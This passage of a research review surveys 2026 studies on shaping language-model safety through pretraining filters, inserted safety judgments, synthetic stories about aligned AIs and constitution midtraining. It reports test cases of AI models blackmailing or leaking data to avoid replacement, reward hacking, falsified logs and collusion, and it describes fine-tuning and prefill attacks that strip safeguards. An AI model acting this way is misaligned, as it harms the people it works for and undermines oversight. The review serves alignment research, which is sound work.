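The filtered models did about as well as chance on the format that is harder to guess. The table gives little evidence about timing, because O'Brien and colleagues filtered both stages of every filtered model and varied only the strength of the filter. Switching the strong filter between pretraining and midtraining made a difference of only 0.6 percentage points. A model filtered in just one stage would show whether dangerous documents do more damage early or late.

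The team fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed topics. After 10,000 steps, these models still had less knowledge of those topics than the unfiltered one. The team mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Circuit breaking rapidly stopped working when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, while the filtered models were unaffected. However, a filtered model could still answer a dangerous question if the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking helped against that, so the team recommends using both. No combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the passage.

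O'Brien and colleagues also had another model write false versions of the dangerous papers, which they mixed into midtraining. This worked no better than filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the models still learned enough about the subject from the false papers to make better guesses.

O'Brien and colleagues reconcile their findings with those of Maini and Li by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Precise facts about a virus come from few documents, so a model that never sees those documents won't know the facts. Being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request requires no particular facts. A model can pick up such behavior from almost any text, and seeing examples of it may help later training suppress it. In support of this, O'Brien and colleagues tested some of Maini and colleagues' models and found that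 the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones. They present the distinction as a hypothesis, but it fits the results well. It also means that the 100 percent model's poor results in Sam and colleagues' experiment, which tested for general harmfulness, are not evidence against filtering out dangerous technical knowledge.

### Safety judgments inserted throughout the text

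Filtering can fail even for knowledge if the model can infer the missing facts from the text that remains. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond Safe Data* with an invented medical world. Their training text described which drugs cause which outcomes. They counted a statement as harmful only if it went from a bad outcome to its cause, as in "heart failure can be caused by drug B", because a poisoner could use it to choose a drug. They treated the reverse, "drug B leads to heart failure", as useful information about side effects.

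They trained small models with 135 million parameters on different versions of this text. They then tested how often each model revealed a harmful cause when an attacker wrote the first word of its reply, and how often it did so after benign fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Success of attacks on the reply | Success after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
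| Harmful statements rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Harmful statements removed, safety judgments added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The filtered model had learned from harmless examples to reverse the relation between drug and outcome, and it applied the same step to dangerous drugs. Removing every mention of a bad outcome brought both attack rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter was similarly broad but did little harm to their models' performance, perhaps because dangerous biology is a small part of the web, while bad outcomes were a large part of this invented world. The rewriting result is weaker evidence against Maini and colleagues' approach because the rewritten statements followed simple templates and didn't explain anything at length.

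The method in the last row is Safety Reflection Pretraining. Each document is split into segments of about 100 words, and a small classifier labels each segment "Safe" or "Unsafe", adding a category such as violence if it is unsafe. The label is inserted right after the segment. An unsafe label is followed by a marker that ends the text, so the model learns to stop there. The team adds the same kind of labels to the example responses in supervised fine-tuning. As the finished model writes a reply, it regularly labels what it has written so far. Maini and colleagues' tag is less suited to this kind of self-check because it can appear before the harmful content it refers to.

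The team also trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Ordinary models, Maini and colleagues' published model and the new models all refused nearly every direct harmful request. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, attacks on the first two succeeded more than 75 percent of the time. With SafeBeam, the rate for Maini and colleagues' model was still above 60 percent. The rate for the new models was 7 percent. The models also differed in their data and post-training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two kinds of labels.

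In a comparison that bears more directly on timing, Li and colleagues trained one model with safety judgments in both pretraining and post-training, and another with judgments only in post-training. The first recognized 91.2 percent of unsafe responses and the second 80.4 percent, though the first also raised slightly more false alarms. Both withstood benign fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model that had learned the habit only in post-training quickly lost it, while the other was more robust. Including pretraining helped models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. However, the model with judgments in both stages had far more practice, so the amount of practice could again explain much of the difference.

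The protection also depends on the company that runs the model. In the main tests, the team mixed 30 safety examples into the attacker's data and started every reply with the marker that begins a judgment. Removing both measures raised the attack success rate from 0 to 20.8 percent after benign fine-tuning and from 7 to 79.5 percent after harmful fine-tuning. Anyone who can download the weights can leave out both measures, so safety judgments from the first token are not enough to protect openly released models.

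Li and colleagues suggest, but do not show, that developers of larger models might not need to start that early. Among models that learned to make safety judgments only in post-training, the larger ones were much better at it, which narrowed the gap with models that learned during pretraining. Adding safety judgments only to the later part of pretraining might therefore preserve much of the benefit and save the cost of labeling the rest.

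## Stories of well-behaved AI inserted early or late

Pretraining text contains a great deal of writing about AI, including film summaries in which a computer turns on its crew, news reports about chatbots that lie, and research papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. When developers later train a language model to answer as an AI assistant, the model may reproduce the misbehavior that this material attributes to AIs. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

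The idea relies on language models' known ability to act on descriptions they have only read. For example, a model that has read articles saying a chatbot called Heron answers in rhyme might start to rhyme when a prompt calls it Heron, even if its training text never included one of Heron's answers. *Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice and colleagues, uses "alignment prior" for the mix of good and bad behavior that a model produces when a prompt gives it a particular role. If reading about bad AIs can worsen that mix, reading about good ones should improve it. Developers can write as many documents about good AIs as they like and choose when the model reads them.

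### The documents and the questions

Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion more. They estimate that each model cost about $35,000 to train from scratch.

The misalignment test consisted of 4,174 questions written by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. The misaligned action is tempting because it would help an AI achieve almost any goal, for instance by gaining resources or avoiding a shutdown. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. Claude based 2,671 of the questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety and the other 1,503 on a textbook.

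For each article question, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation, takes the aligned action and avoids the alternative for stated reasons. They wrote a similar number in which the AI takes the misaligned action. The documents imitate research papers, news stories, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. The models wrote no documents for the textbook questions, so those questions test whether any effect extends beyond the situations in the documents.

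In the main experiment, synthetic documents of one kind made up about 1 percent of the tokens in both pretraining and midtraining. For another model, a keyword filter removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, including most mentions of AI. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
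| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. But random answers would give a rate of 50 percent, and so would always picking the first option, because the team asked every question in both orders. The ordinary model had a rate close to that, 45 percent, and the strongest bias toward one answer position of any model in the study. It may have had hardly any preference between the two actions, in which case the documents gave it a preference rather than correcting a bad one.

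### The whole run, the last tenth or the last hundredth

To study timing, Tice and colleagues trained models on ordinary text first and added the documents about aligned AIs later. One model got 500 million tokens of these synthetic documents spread over midtraining, the last 9 percent of the run. Another finished midtraining without them, then trained on 1 billion more tokens, half from the synthetic documents and half repeated from midtraining.

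All the models then had the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference optimization on about 270,000 pairs of responses. Both stages included some safety examples. The table gives the rate of misaligned choices on the article questions. In the last column, each test began with a statement that the model is a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant.

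| When the model got the documents | Synthetic tokens | Before post-training | After post-training | After post-training, with the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Final 1% only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Before post-training, models scored better when the documents were inserted later, as recency would predict. Post-training then raised the misalignment rate of all three models trained on the documents when they were run without a system prompt. The team attributes such increases to mismatched content, because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests, while the documents concerned deception and power-seeking.

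The clearest sign that early exposure helps comes from comparing the model that got synthetic documents throughout with the one that got them only in midtraining. Both trained on the same synthetic documents during midtraining, so recency can't explain a difference between them. The 5 billion synthetic tokens in pretraining didn't improve the score at the end of midtraining, but the model that had them scored 11 percentage points better after post-training. Testing only the base models would have missed this difference. However, the model with the early documents also got eleven times as many synthetic tokens, so its better retention could come from the amount rather than the timing.

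The final-1% model did 9 points better than the midtraining-only model, which fits neither explanation. It should have done worst if documents had to come early to survive post-training, and it should have tied with the midtraining-only model if only the amount mattered. Its documents came later in training and made up half of the text instead of 1 percent. The team had also raised the learning rate back to its midtraining peak for this extra training, so the documents could still change the weights substantially.

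The 2-point gap between inserting documents throughout and adding them in the final 1 percent is too small to support a ranking, and it shrinks to 0.1 points with the statement about being helpful, honest and harmless. On the textbook questions, insertion throughout did better by 1.6 to 3.9 points, depending on the system prompt. But when the team repeated the comparison with most writing about AI filtered out of the ordinary text, late insertion did better with no system prompt, by 11.9 to 15.6 percent, and worse with the other three prompts. Each figure comes from one training run, and the paper's error bars cover only variations in the wording and order of the questions.

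The results for midtraining alone are more consistent. It came last of the three schedules on the article questions under all four system prompts, with and without the filter. The paper concludes that midtraining captures most of the benefit of alignment documents, which is somewhat generous, since after post-training it captured between about half and four-fifths, depending on the prompt.

The team also tested whether alignment would last by fine-tuning the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Misalignment rates generally stayed at their post-training levels, regardless of the pretraining mix. An early draft had reported that such fine-tuning pulls models back toward their pretraining tendencies, but that test used about a sixth as much data, and the larger test did not show the effect.

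### When bad examples helped

Documents about misaligned AIs made models more misaligned when given late, as the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis predicts. Models that got them only in midtraining chose the misaligned action 67.2 percent of the time before post-training and 44.6 percent after it. For models that got them in the final 1 percent, the rates were 73.5 and 45.7 percent. These results are the paper's best evidence for the hypothesis, because the rates before post-training are well above chance and those after it exceed the ordinary model's 34.9 percent.

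The model that got such documents throughout ended up at 26.9 percent. Despite training on 5.5 billion tokens about misbehaving AIs, it behaved better than the ordinary model under every system prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the bad behavior easier for post-training to suppress, as with the toxic text in Li, Chen and colleagues' experiment.

That may be right, but the improvement began before post-training. The model's misalignment rate dropped substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of documents about misaligned AIs had not changed. The team found no obvious error in its setup. However, the models first practiced multiple-choice questions during midtraining, so scores from before and after that point may not be comparable. If the result holds up, the same kind of document can make a model safer when it appears throughout training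 and less safe when it appears only at the end. So far the result rests on a single run, and the two models that saw the documents late also saw far fewer of them.

### Costs to capability

After post-training, the ordinary model averaged 49 percent on seven capability tests. Models trained on documents about aligned AIs averaged 45 percent if the documents appeared throughout and 47 percent with either late schedule. The early documents seemed especially harmful on two tests of everyday science and physical reasoning, where scores fell from 85 to 74 percent and from 66 to 55 percent.

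Starting early probably doesn't reliably cause those two losses. They disappeared in the version with filtered text, which scored 84 and 66 percent on the same tests but dropped from 35 to 24 percent in math. These differences suggest ordinary variation between runs, which the team could not afford to measure. The evidence is consistent with a small overall loss in performance, but doesn't show that one schedule reduces performance less than another.

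### Order or content

In an online discussion of the early draft, a reader asked whether alignment persisted through post-training because of the order of the data or because of its content. The reader proposed fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model on the same number of the same documents, then applying the usual post-training and further fine-tuning. The reader leaned toward content, and gave a 50 percent chance that this model would retain its alignment about as well. The team agreed that the comparison was worth making. It also gave a practical reason to put the documents before post-training. Later fine-tuning often damages capabilities, so developers have reason not to give up the last steps of a run.

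The final-1% model in the finished paper is close to this experiment, but it got a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the model trained with them throughout. It still nearly matched that model, which supports the reader's guess. The midtraining-only result is evidence against explaining the effect by the documents' content alone, since the documents were the same and only their placement and concentration differed.

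The reader also suspected that much of the effect came from how closely the documents resembled the test. The team's experiments with fiction support this. One set of texts added a loyal AI companion to public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, and another told stories about a virtuous character known only by a newly invented token. Both did much worse than the documents written around the test situations, even though the rewritten novels came to 881 million tokens. The team thinks that too much of a long story is plot and scenery, or that a model this small can't apply a lesson from a gentle adventure to a high-stakes decision. The textbook questions only partly address the reader's suspicion, since they cover the same familiar AI safety topics in the same format.

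A model can also score well without synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues ran their test on OLMo-3 7B, an openly released model of similar size trained without these documents. It chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, the same rate as the final-1% model.

### Equal amounts, early and late

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, compared early and late insertion using equal amounts of inserted text. Instead of stories about AIs, they inserted short reflections in an AI's voice into about a tenth of their pretraining documents. Another language model wrote the reflections, following a constitution of values. The reflections average 53 tokens. Each one responds to the preceding part of the document and follows a marker that also introduces the assistant's replies in post-training.

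The larger models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One model trained on the reflections throughout the run. Another trained on text without reflections until midtraining, when it was given the same documents with the same reflections included. It then learned only from the reflections, because it had already learned from the rest of the text, so both models learned from exactly the same tokens. Both then had identical supervised fine-tuning, with example replies written in the same voice as the reflections.

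The model with early reflections did clearly better on tests of values than the one with late reflections. On a benchmark of moral dilemmas that neither the reflections nor the post-training targeted, it chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often. It also scored 14 points higher on the harder questions about the constitution. The model with late reflections did no better on the dilemmas than a model with none, but it was at least as good as the early one at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

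Recency would have favored the late model, so it can't explain the early model's lead. The learning rate, which fell during midtraining in this experiment, might explain part of it. Minder and colleagues also trained only one model for each schedule. In their smaller models, which had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, the lead on the dilemmas was only about 4 points. They take the larger lead in the larger models as a sign that small experiments underestimate the effect of early training, but two sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

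The early model lost its advantage on the dilemmas when the team used ordinary assistant replies in post-training instead of replies in the matching voice. Later training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the values of all the models, but the early ones stayed ahead. It also raised the success rate of harmful requests from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, and starting early did not clearly protect against this. Mixing in 3,000 of the old safety examples prevented most of this damage.

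An early start may matter mainly when the test is unlike the training documents, which would reconcile these results with the strong performance of the final-1% model. Tice and colleagues tested models on situations from their documents or on closely related ones, and concentrated training late in the run may be enough for those. The moral dilemmas were less similar to anything in the reflections. The form of the text may also matter, because reflections in the third person barely improved the smaller models' scores on the constitution, and the documents about aligned AIs all describe them from the outside.

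### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI tried the original documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model it had released in 2025. After standard pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs, roughly 340 million tokens with nothing else mixed in. Another trained on the same number of documents about misaligned AIs, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same reasoning training, which combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other questions with checkable answers. Afterward, they were about equally capable.

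The company deliberately left safety training out of the experiment because it could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents. It then tested the models at increasing distances from the documents.

- **The original two-choice questions.** The model with aligned documents did best and the one with misaligned documents did worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller again on the textbook questions. All three models had much higher scores than the 6.9-billion-parameter ones.
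- **Chat tests.** These covered deception in conversations adapted from real ChatGPT traffic, compliance with OpenAI's published rules, blackmail and several other behaviors. The two kinds of documents led to similar scores on all but two tests. Aligned documents gave the better result on blackmail, and misaligned documents did so on a test of concern for human well-being.
- **Agent tests.** Here the models could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks. Average scores for the three models did not differ significantly. The model with aligned documents was the best of the three on two of the tests, which involved collusion and falsified logs, and the worst on another.

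On the chat tests, models trained on either set of documents were at least as well aligned as models trained on neither. OpenAI tentatively suggests that reading about alignment failures of any kind makes the subject more prominent in the model, which may help it pick up good behavior during reinforcement learning. This would fit the odd result for misaligned documents in the smaller models, and would mean that the topic of the stories mattered more than their moral.

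The test is good evidence that adding a few hundred million tokens of these documents in midtraining will not make a reasoning model behave well as an agent. It is weaker evidence about timing, because OpenAI tried only one insertion point. That point was also close to the placement whose effect lasted least in the smaller models, though the documents were much more concentrated this time. The effect might have lasted better if the documents had been added earlier or in a larger amount.

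The test also doesn't show how such documents interact with safety training. In the smaller models, the benefit that remained was a lower misalignment rate after post-training that included safety examples. The documents might make safety training more effective by giving it a better starting point, and an experiment without safety training can't detect that. Training on other documents, such as the explanations of a model's principles used in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), could also generalize further.

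### Stated values and later training

Two studies from September 2026 suggest how midtrained values can fade without any sign in conversation. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) gave a model with about 110 billion parameters the invented job of choosing ships for trade routes. During midtraining, the model read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

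The team then replaced 164 of the practice examples at the end of training with ones in which profit took priority over the charter. This tiny amount of contrary training outweighed the large amount of text used earlier, and the rate fell to 13 percent. In conversation, the model's answers still showed about as much knowledge of the charter and support for it as before.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect, even when the practice tasks never contradicted the charter. In a smaller model, the advantage in charter-following from midtraining on the charter, compared with a control, was 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning reduced the advantage only slightly. The model often discussed the charter's rules in its reasoning, sometimes quoting them word for word, and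 then chose the profitable ship anyway.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar split. They added midtraining documents that present reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as acceptable, hoping that a model that later learned to reward hack would not become misaligned more broadly. The model spoke favorably of reward hacking but still became more broadly misaligned. The same message did prevent the broader misalignment when it was given in the prompts during reinforcement learning, while the model was learning to cheat.

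Geodesic Research, the nonprofit that ran the original experiments, now thinks long reinforcement learning may be the most critical source of misalignment and is testing which earlier training can withstand it. It has largely given up full pretraining runs. It argues that midtraining "can do the job", that starting from existing models lets it work with larger ones, and that AI companies find a midtraining stage easier to adopt. These reasons are sensible, but the decision leaves the early schedule untested against reinforcement learning, even though that schedule did best after post-training in Geodesic's own results.

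## Teaching principles before demonstrating behavior

Stories about well-behaved AIs give a model a general picture of how AIs act. A developer can also write documents about the principles a particular model should follow, and train the model on them before training it on examples of the right behavior. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are statements of such principles.

*Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li and colleagues, gives a reason for teaching principles first. Developers usually teach a spec through demonstrations, which are conversations where an assistant behaves as the spec requires. A demonstration shows what to do but often doesn't show why. Suppose an assistant in the training data declines to read an employee's private messages. It may be protecting people's privacy, or it may be following a narrow rule about that messaging program. Both explanations fit the example,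 but they lead to different behavior when someone asks for the employee's medical file. A model that has already read the reason might interpret the example correctly.

### Two values from the same cheese data

To test this, Li and colleagues took two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B, which had only been pretrained. The demonstrations were conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because cream cheese is cheap and easy to find, because it is American, or for no further reason.

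One copy of the model first trained on documents that attributed the cheese preferences to a belief in affordable, accessible things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for American culture. Both copies then went through supervised fine-tuning on the same cheese conversations.

In tests on subjects other than cheese, the first copy consistently preferred the more affordable option in areas such as art, transportation and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the same values less strongly, so the conversations strengthened values that the documents had already introduced.

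Neither recency nor the number of demonstrations can explain the difference between the two copies, because their last stage of training was identical. The experiment is good evidence that earlier text can change what a model learns from later examples. It doesn't show that the text has to come earlier, since both copies were trained on their documents at the same point.

### An email agent that learns of its replacement

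Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. In their test, a model works as a company's email agent and reads messages showing that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing harm, such as by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee.

The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist thought about impermanence. The demonstrations were single exchanges between a user and an assistant, without tools or long email histories. The table shows how often two models from Alibaba's Qwen family took a harmful action.

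| Added training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row follows the first stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model on responses containing reasoning about the rules before the answer. Neither the documents alone nor the demonstrations alone came close to the combined result. The documents also reduced the need to train on written reasoning. Models trained on the documents and then on demonstrations without reasoning still did better than the models in the middle row.

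The advantage depends on how many demonstrations there are. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. Qwen2.5 models trained on the documents needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to do as well as those that weren't. For Qwen3, they needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did.

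But on Qwen3 the gap closed at the top of the range, where models trained on demonstrations with reasoning also came close to zero harmful actions. The test may have become too easy to distinguish the methods, or enough good demonstrations may make the documents unnecessary. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method might add little to the large amounts of reasoning training that AI companies use. Each point in this comparison came from a single training run.

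They also compared three versions of the spec, all with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third broke them into many subrules and was as long as the second. Both longer versions reduced harmful behavior more than the short one, but adding reasons was better at keeping models from reinterpreting a rule to justify doing harm. On Qwen2.5, this happened in 20 percent of cases with the rules alone, 12 percent with subrules, and 2 percent with reasons.

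### Whether the principles have to come first

In their main comparisons, Li and colleagues tested training on documents followed by demonstrations against training on either one alone. These comparisons did not include a model that saw the demonstrations first or saw both shuffled together, so they show that combining the two works better than using either alone, but not whether the order matters. The case for putting principles first therefore rests mostly on the argument about interpretation.

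The email experiment introduced the documents about the spec fairly late, when the Qwen models had already been through ordinary post-training and were working assistants. Whatever the documents did, they needed at most to come before the demonstrations on the same subject, not before all demonstrations.

These experiments don't address one argument for training on the documents earlier. A model that already knows it is an AI in training could take the documents as a description of how its developers want it to appear, and pretend to match it. A base model doesn't think of itself as an AI in training, so the easiest thing for it to learn is that the assistant it later becomes has these principles. This concern probably matters more for capable models than for an 8-billion-parameter one. However, a capable model might also work out later that the documents were synthetic, no matter when it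 was trained on them.

Baines and colleagues came closest to varying the order, in an appendix to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained one 12-billion-parameter model on the documents before instruction tuning and another on the same documents nine-tenths of the way through it. They plotted the results but drew no conclusion about timing. Both models still received the documents before the demonstrations of the task used for testing.

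### Claude's constitution

Anthropic reached a similar method while trying to fix its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) investigates why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of those models' safety training was chat without tool use. The team concluded that in situations unlike that training, the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories, much as the idea of self-fulfilling misalignment predicts. As evidence, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one such test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

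The team therefore trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that act well, then fine-tuned it on a small, general set of conversations. Its blackmail rate was 19 percent, compared with 65 percent for a model that skipped the documents. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. The later fine-tuning taught the model the chat format and little else, so the documents must account for most of the difference.

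Kutasov and colleagues also tested a different format, rewriting the documents as conversations in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the same content. Models trained on these conversations recalled the constitution less accurately than models trained on the original documents. The team suspects that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas chat data mainly teaches them how to use facts they already have. This is a reason to teach principles in a separate stage, but it doesn't show when that stage should come.

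#### Four starting points for reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the gains survive reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model:

| Version | Constitution documents | Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | General chat and agent data |
| 2 | Yes | The same general data |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality examples of harmless behavior |
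| 4 | Yes | High-quality answers about the model's values |

All four versions then went through reinforcement learning in environments that reward harmlessness. The team tracked blackmail and similar behavior, knowledge of the constitution, and results on a broader automated alignment assessment. The baseline improved during reinforcement learning, but the versions trained on the documents kept their advantage. The team writes that training on the documents also interacted positively with the later training.

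The comparison between the first two versions is the cleanest, because only the documents differ. The other two also have better fine-tuning data, and no version had that data without the documents. The result is therefore good evidence that principles taught early can survive reinforcement learning that rewards the same principles. It provides little evidence about reinforcement learning for other purposes. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards.

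#### Reasons given together with the behavior

Another experiment in *Teaching Claude Why* weakens the case for a separate early stage. The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, a finished model, on about 10,000 demonstrations of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests. Average misbehavior across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the demonstrations also contained explicit ethical reasoning, the average fell to about 3 percent.

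A third set of examples worked even better for its size. In these examples, the user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice in line with the constitution. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of demonstrations that closely resembled the tests, and the model also scored better on the broader assessment. Most of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution at hand. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19 times as high.

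These conversations teach the principle and the behavior at once, late in training. They are the closest either project comes to a mixed schedule, and they worked very well. However, the starting model had already been through Anthropic's full post-training, so the results aren't comparable with the drop from 65 to 19 percent in a base model.

### Ships, crews and two motives

The most thorough test of early principles is the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues. A small number of contrary examples undid most of the effect of midtraining. The team invented the job used in the experiment so that the models would have few existing opinions about it.

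An AI clerk can choose the crew for a trading run in two ways. Under the Charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill for the run, holds any required specialty, and has completed fewer than three runs that week. The clerk gives the job to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, regardless of price, and uses further rules to break ties. The alternative motive, which the team calls Coin, is to maximize profit by picking the crew with the lowest total quote.

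Suppose two crews qualify. The first has made four runs this year and asks for 600 coins, and the second has made nine and asks for 400. A clerk following the Charter would pick the first crew, while a clerk seeking profit would pick the second. If the first crew asked for only 350, either clerk would pick it, so the example wouldn't reveal the clerk's reason. The team could generate any number of examples of either kind by changing the prices.

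Training had three stages after pretraining. The model first trained on documents about clerks who follow one of the motives, mixed half and half with ordinary text. The full set held about 47.5 million tokens, and the model went through it four times, which gives the 190 million tokens in the headline result. The model then trained on 100 million tokens of general instruction data, and finally on 8,192 examples of the task, twice each. Control models trained only on ordinary text in the first stage.

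The table shows how often the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the Charter when the two motives disagreed.

| Charter tokens in midtraining | All examples fit both motives | 2% of examples favor profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 5% |
| 20 million | 84% | 15% |
| 190 million | 90% | 13% |
| 1 billion | 89% | 17% |

As in the cheese experiment, the first column shows that examples that fit both motives led to very different behavior depending on the documents the model had already trained on. The documents needed those examples to take effect, since before the last stage the 190-million-token model chose the Charter's crew only a third of the time, though many of its answers at that point were unreadable.

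The problem appears in the second column, where just 164 contrary examples brought the rate close to that of a model never trained on the Charter. Training on fifty times as many tokens about the Charter made almost no difference, although the 20-million-token model had a slightly different training recipe. Without the contrary examples, the model followed the Charter however expensive the fair choice became, but after training on them it abandoned the Charter more often as the extra cost rose.

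The examples undid less of the early training in the other direction. A model that had read about profit-seeking clerks chose profit 92 percent of the time, and 2 percent of examples favoring the Charter cut this to 46 percent. Baines and colleagues describe both cases as reversals, but in their full results this second model still chose profit more often than the Charter, which it followed 38 percent of the time. The control model followed the Charter 77 percent of the time after the same examples, so early training evidently still had some effect. In smaller models, the documents gave little protection in either direction.

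### Why so few examples had such an effect

The other 8,028 examples fit both motives, so they gave the model no reason to prefer one over the other. Only the 164 contrary examples, 2 percent of the data, gave direct evidence about motive, and all of them pointed to profit.

Baines and colleagues also tried a balanced mixture, in which 80 percent of the examples fit both motives, 10 percent favored the Charter and 10 percent favored profit. This mixture removed most of the documents' benefit. If the documents worked like a strong prior opinion, they should have determined which motive the model learned when the examples were evenly split. This is more worrying than the main result, because a real training set is likely to contain both good and bad examples.

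The paper gives three sizes for the contrary data: 45,000 tokens in a figure caption, 80,000 in the introduction and 180,000 in an appendix. The 164 examples ran from 300 to 1,200 tokens each, so a single pass should contain between about 49,000 and 197,000 tokens. The two larger numbers fall within that range, but the smallest would require an average of 274 tokens per example, slightly below the stated minimum. Counting both passes would double all three numbers.

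The model learned from far fewer tokens, because the loss covered only the clerk's replies. These replies made up about 2 percent of each example, or between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens in total per pass. By any of these counts, the contrary data were tiny next to 190 million tokens.

The mismatch was smaller than the token counts suggest, though. The final stage used a learning rate ten times higher than midtraining, although it changed only a small set of added weights. Its examples also had the same form as the test, while the documents were memos, audit reports and newspaper articles. And the final stage had the advantage of coming last. Training on the contrary examples before the documents would show how much of the examples' effect came from the order, but the team didn't run that experiment.

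### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Developers can't demonstrate good behavior in every situation, so they hope a model will apply principles it has only read about. Baines and colleagues tested this by leaving two of the Charter's seven crew-selection rules out of the demonstrations: the weekly limit on runs and a tie-breaker based on how often a crew had put off work. The documents covered all seven rules, and this time every demonstration followed the Charter.

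Both the control and the Charter models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, so the documents were unnecessary for those rules. On the two rules that were not demonstrated, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19 to 53 percent and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's score from 26 to 37 percent.

The team calls this weak. The first gain is substantial for rules the model never saw in fine-tuning data, but a developer could not rely on a clerk that breaks such a rule almost half the time.

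Even that gain came partly from examples. Half of the documents worked through a specific case, and when the team replaced the cases for these two rules with general descriptions, the benefit shrank in both models. In a separate test, the team removed the worked cases for every rule and used examples that fit both motives. A 12-billion-parameter model followed the Charter 22 percent of the time with no documents, 37 percent with descriptions alone and 65 percent with the usual documents. Much of what looks like teaching principles first may therefore be demonstrating behavior through reports instead of conversations.

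A second invented world gave a more discouraging result. Python 4 is a fictional programming language with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. The models trained first on documents about eight of its rules, then on programs that used only four of them. On problems that called for one of the other four, GLM-4.5-Air used the rule 75 percent of the time before training on the programs, 68 percent after 256 examples and 50 percent after 1,024. A smaller Gemma model dropped from 48 to 9 percent. Training on half of the rules made the models less likely to use the rest, even though no program contradicted them.

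If values work the same way, a developer who demonstrates only some of a model's principles may weaken the others. But coding habits aren't values, and including a few examples of every rule may be enough to fix the problem.

### Reproducing model spec midtraining

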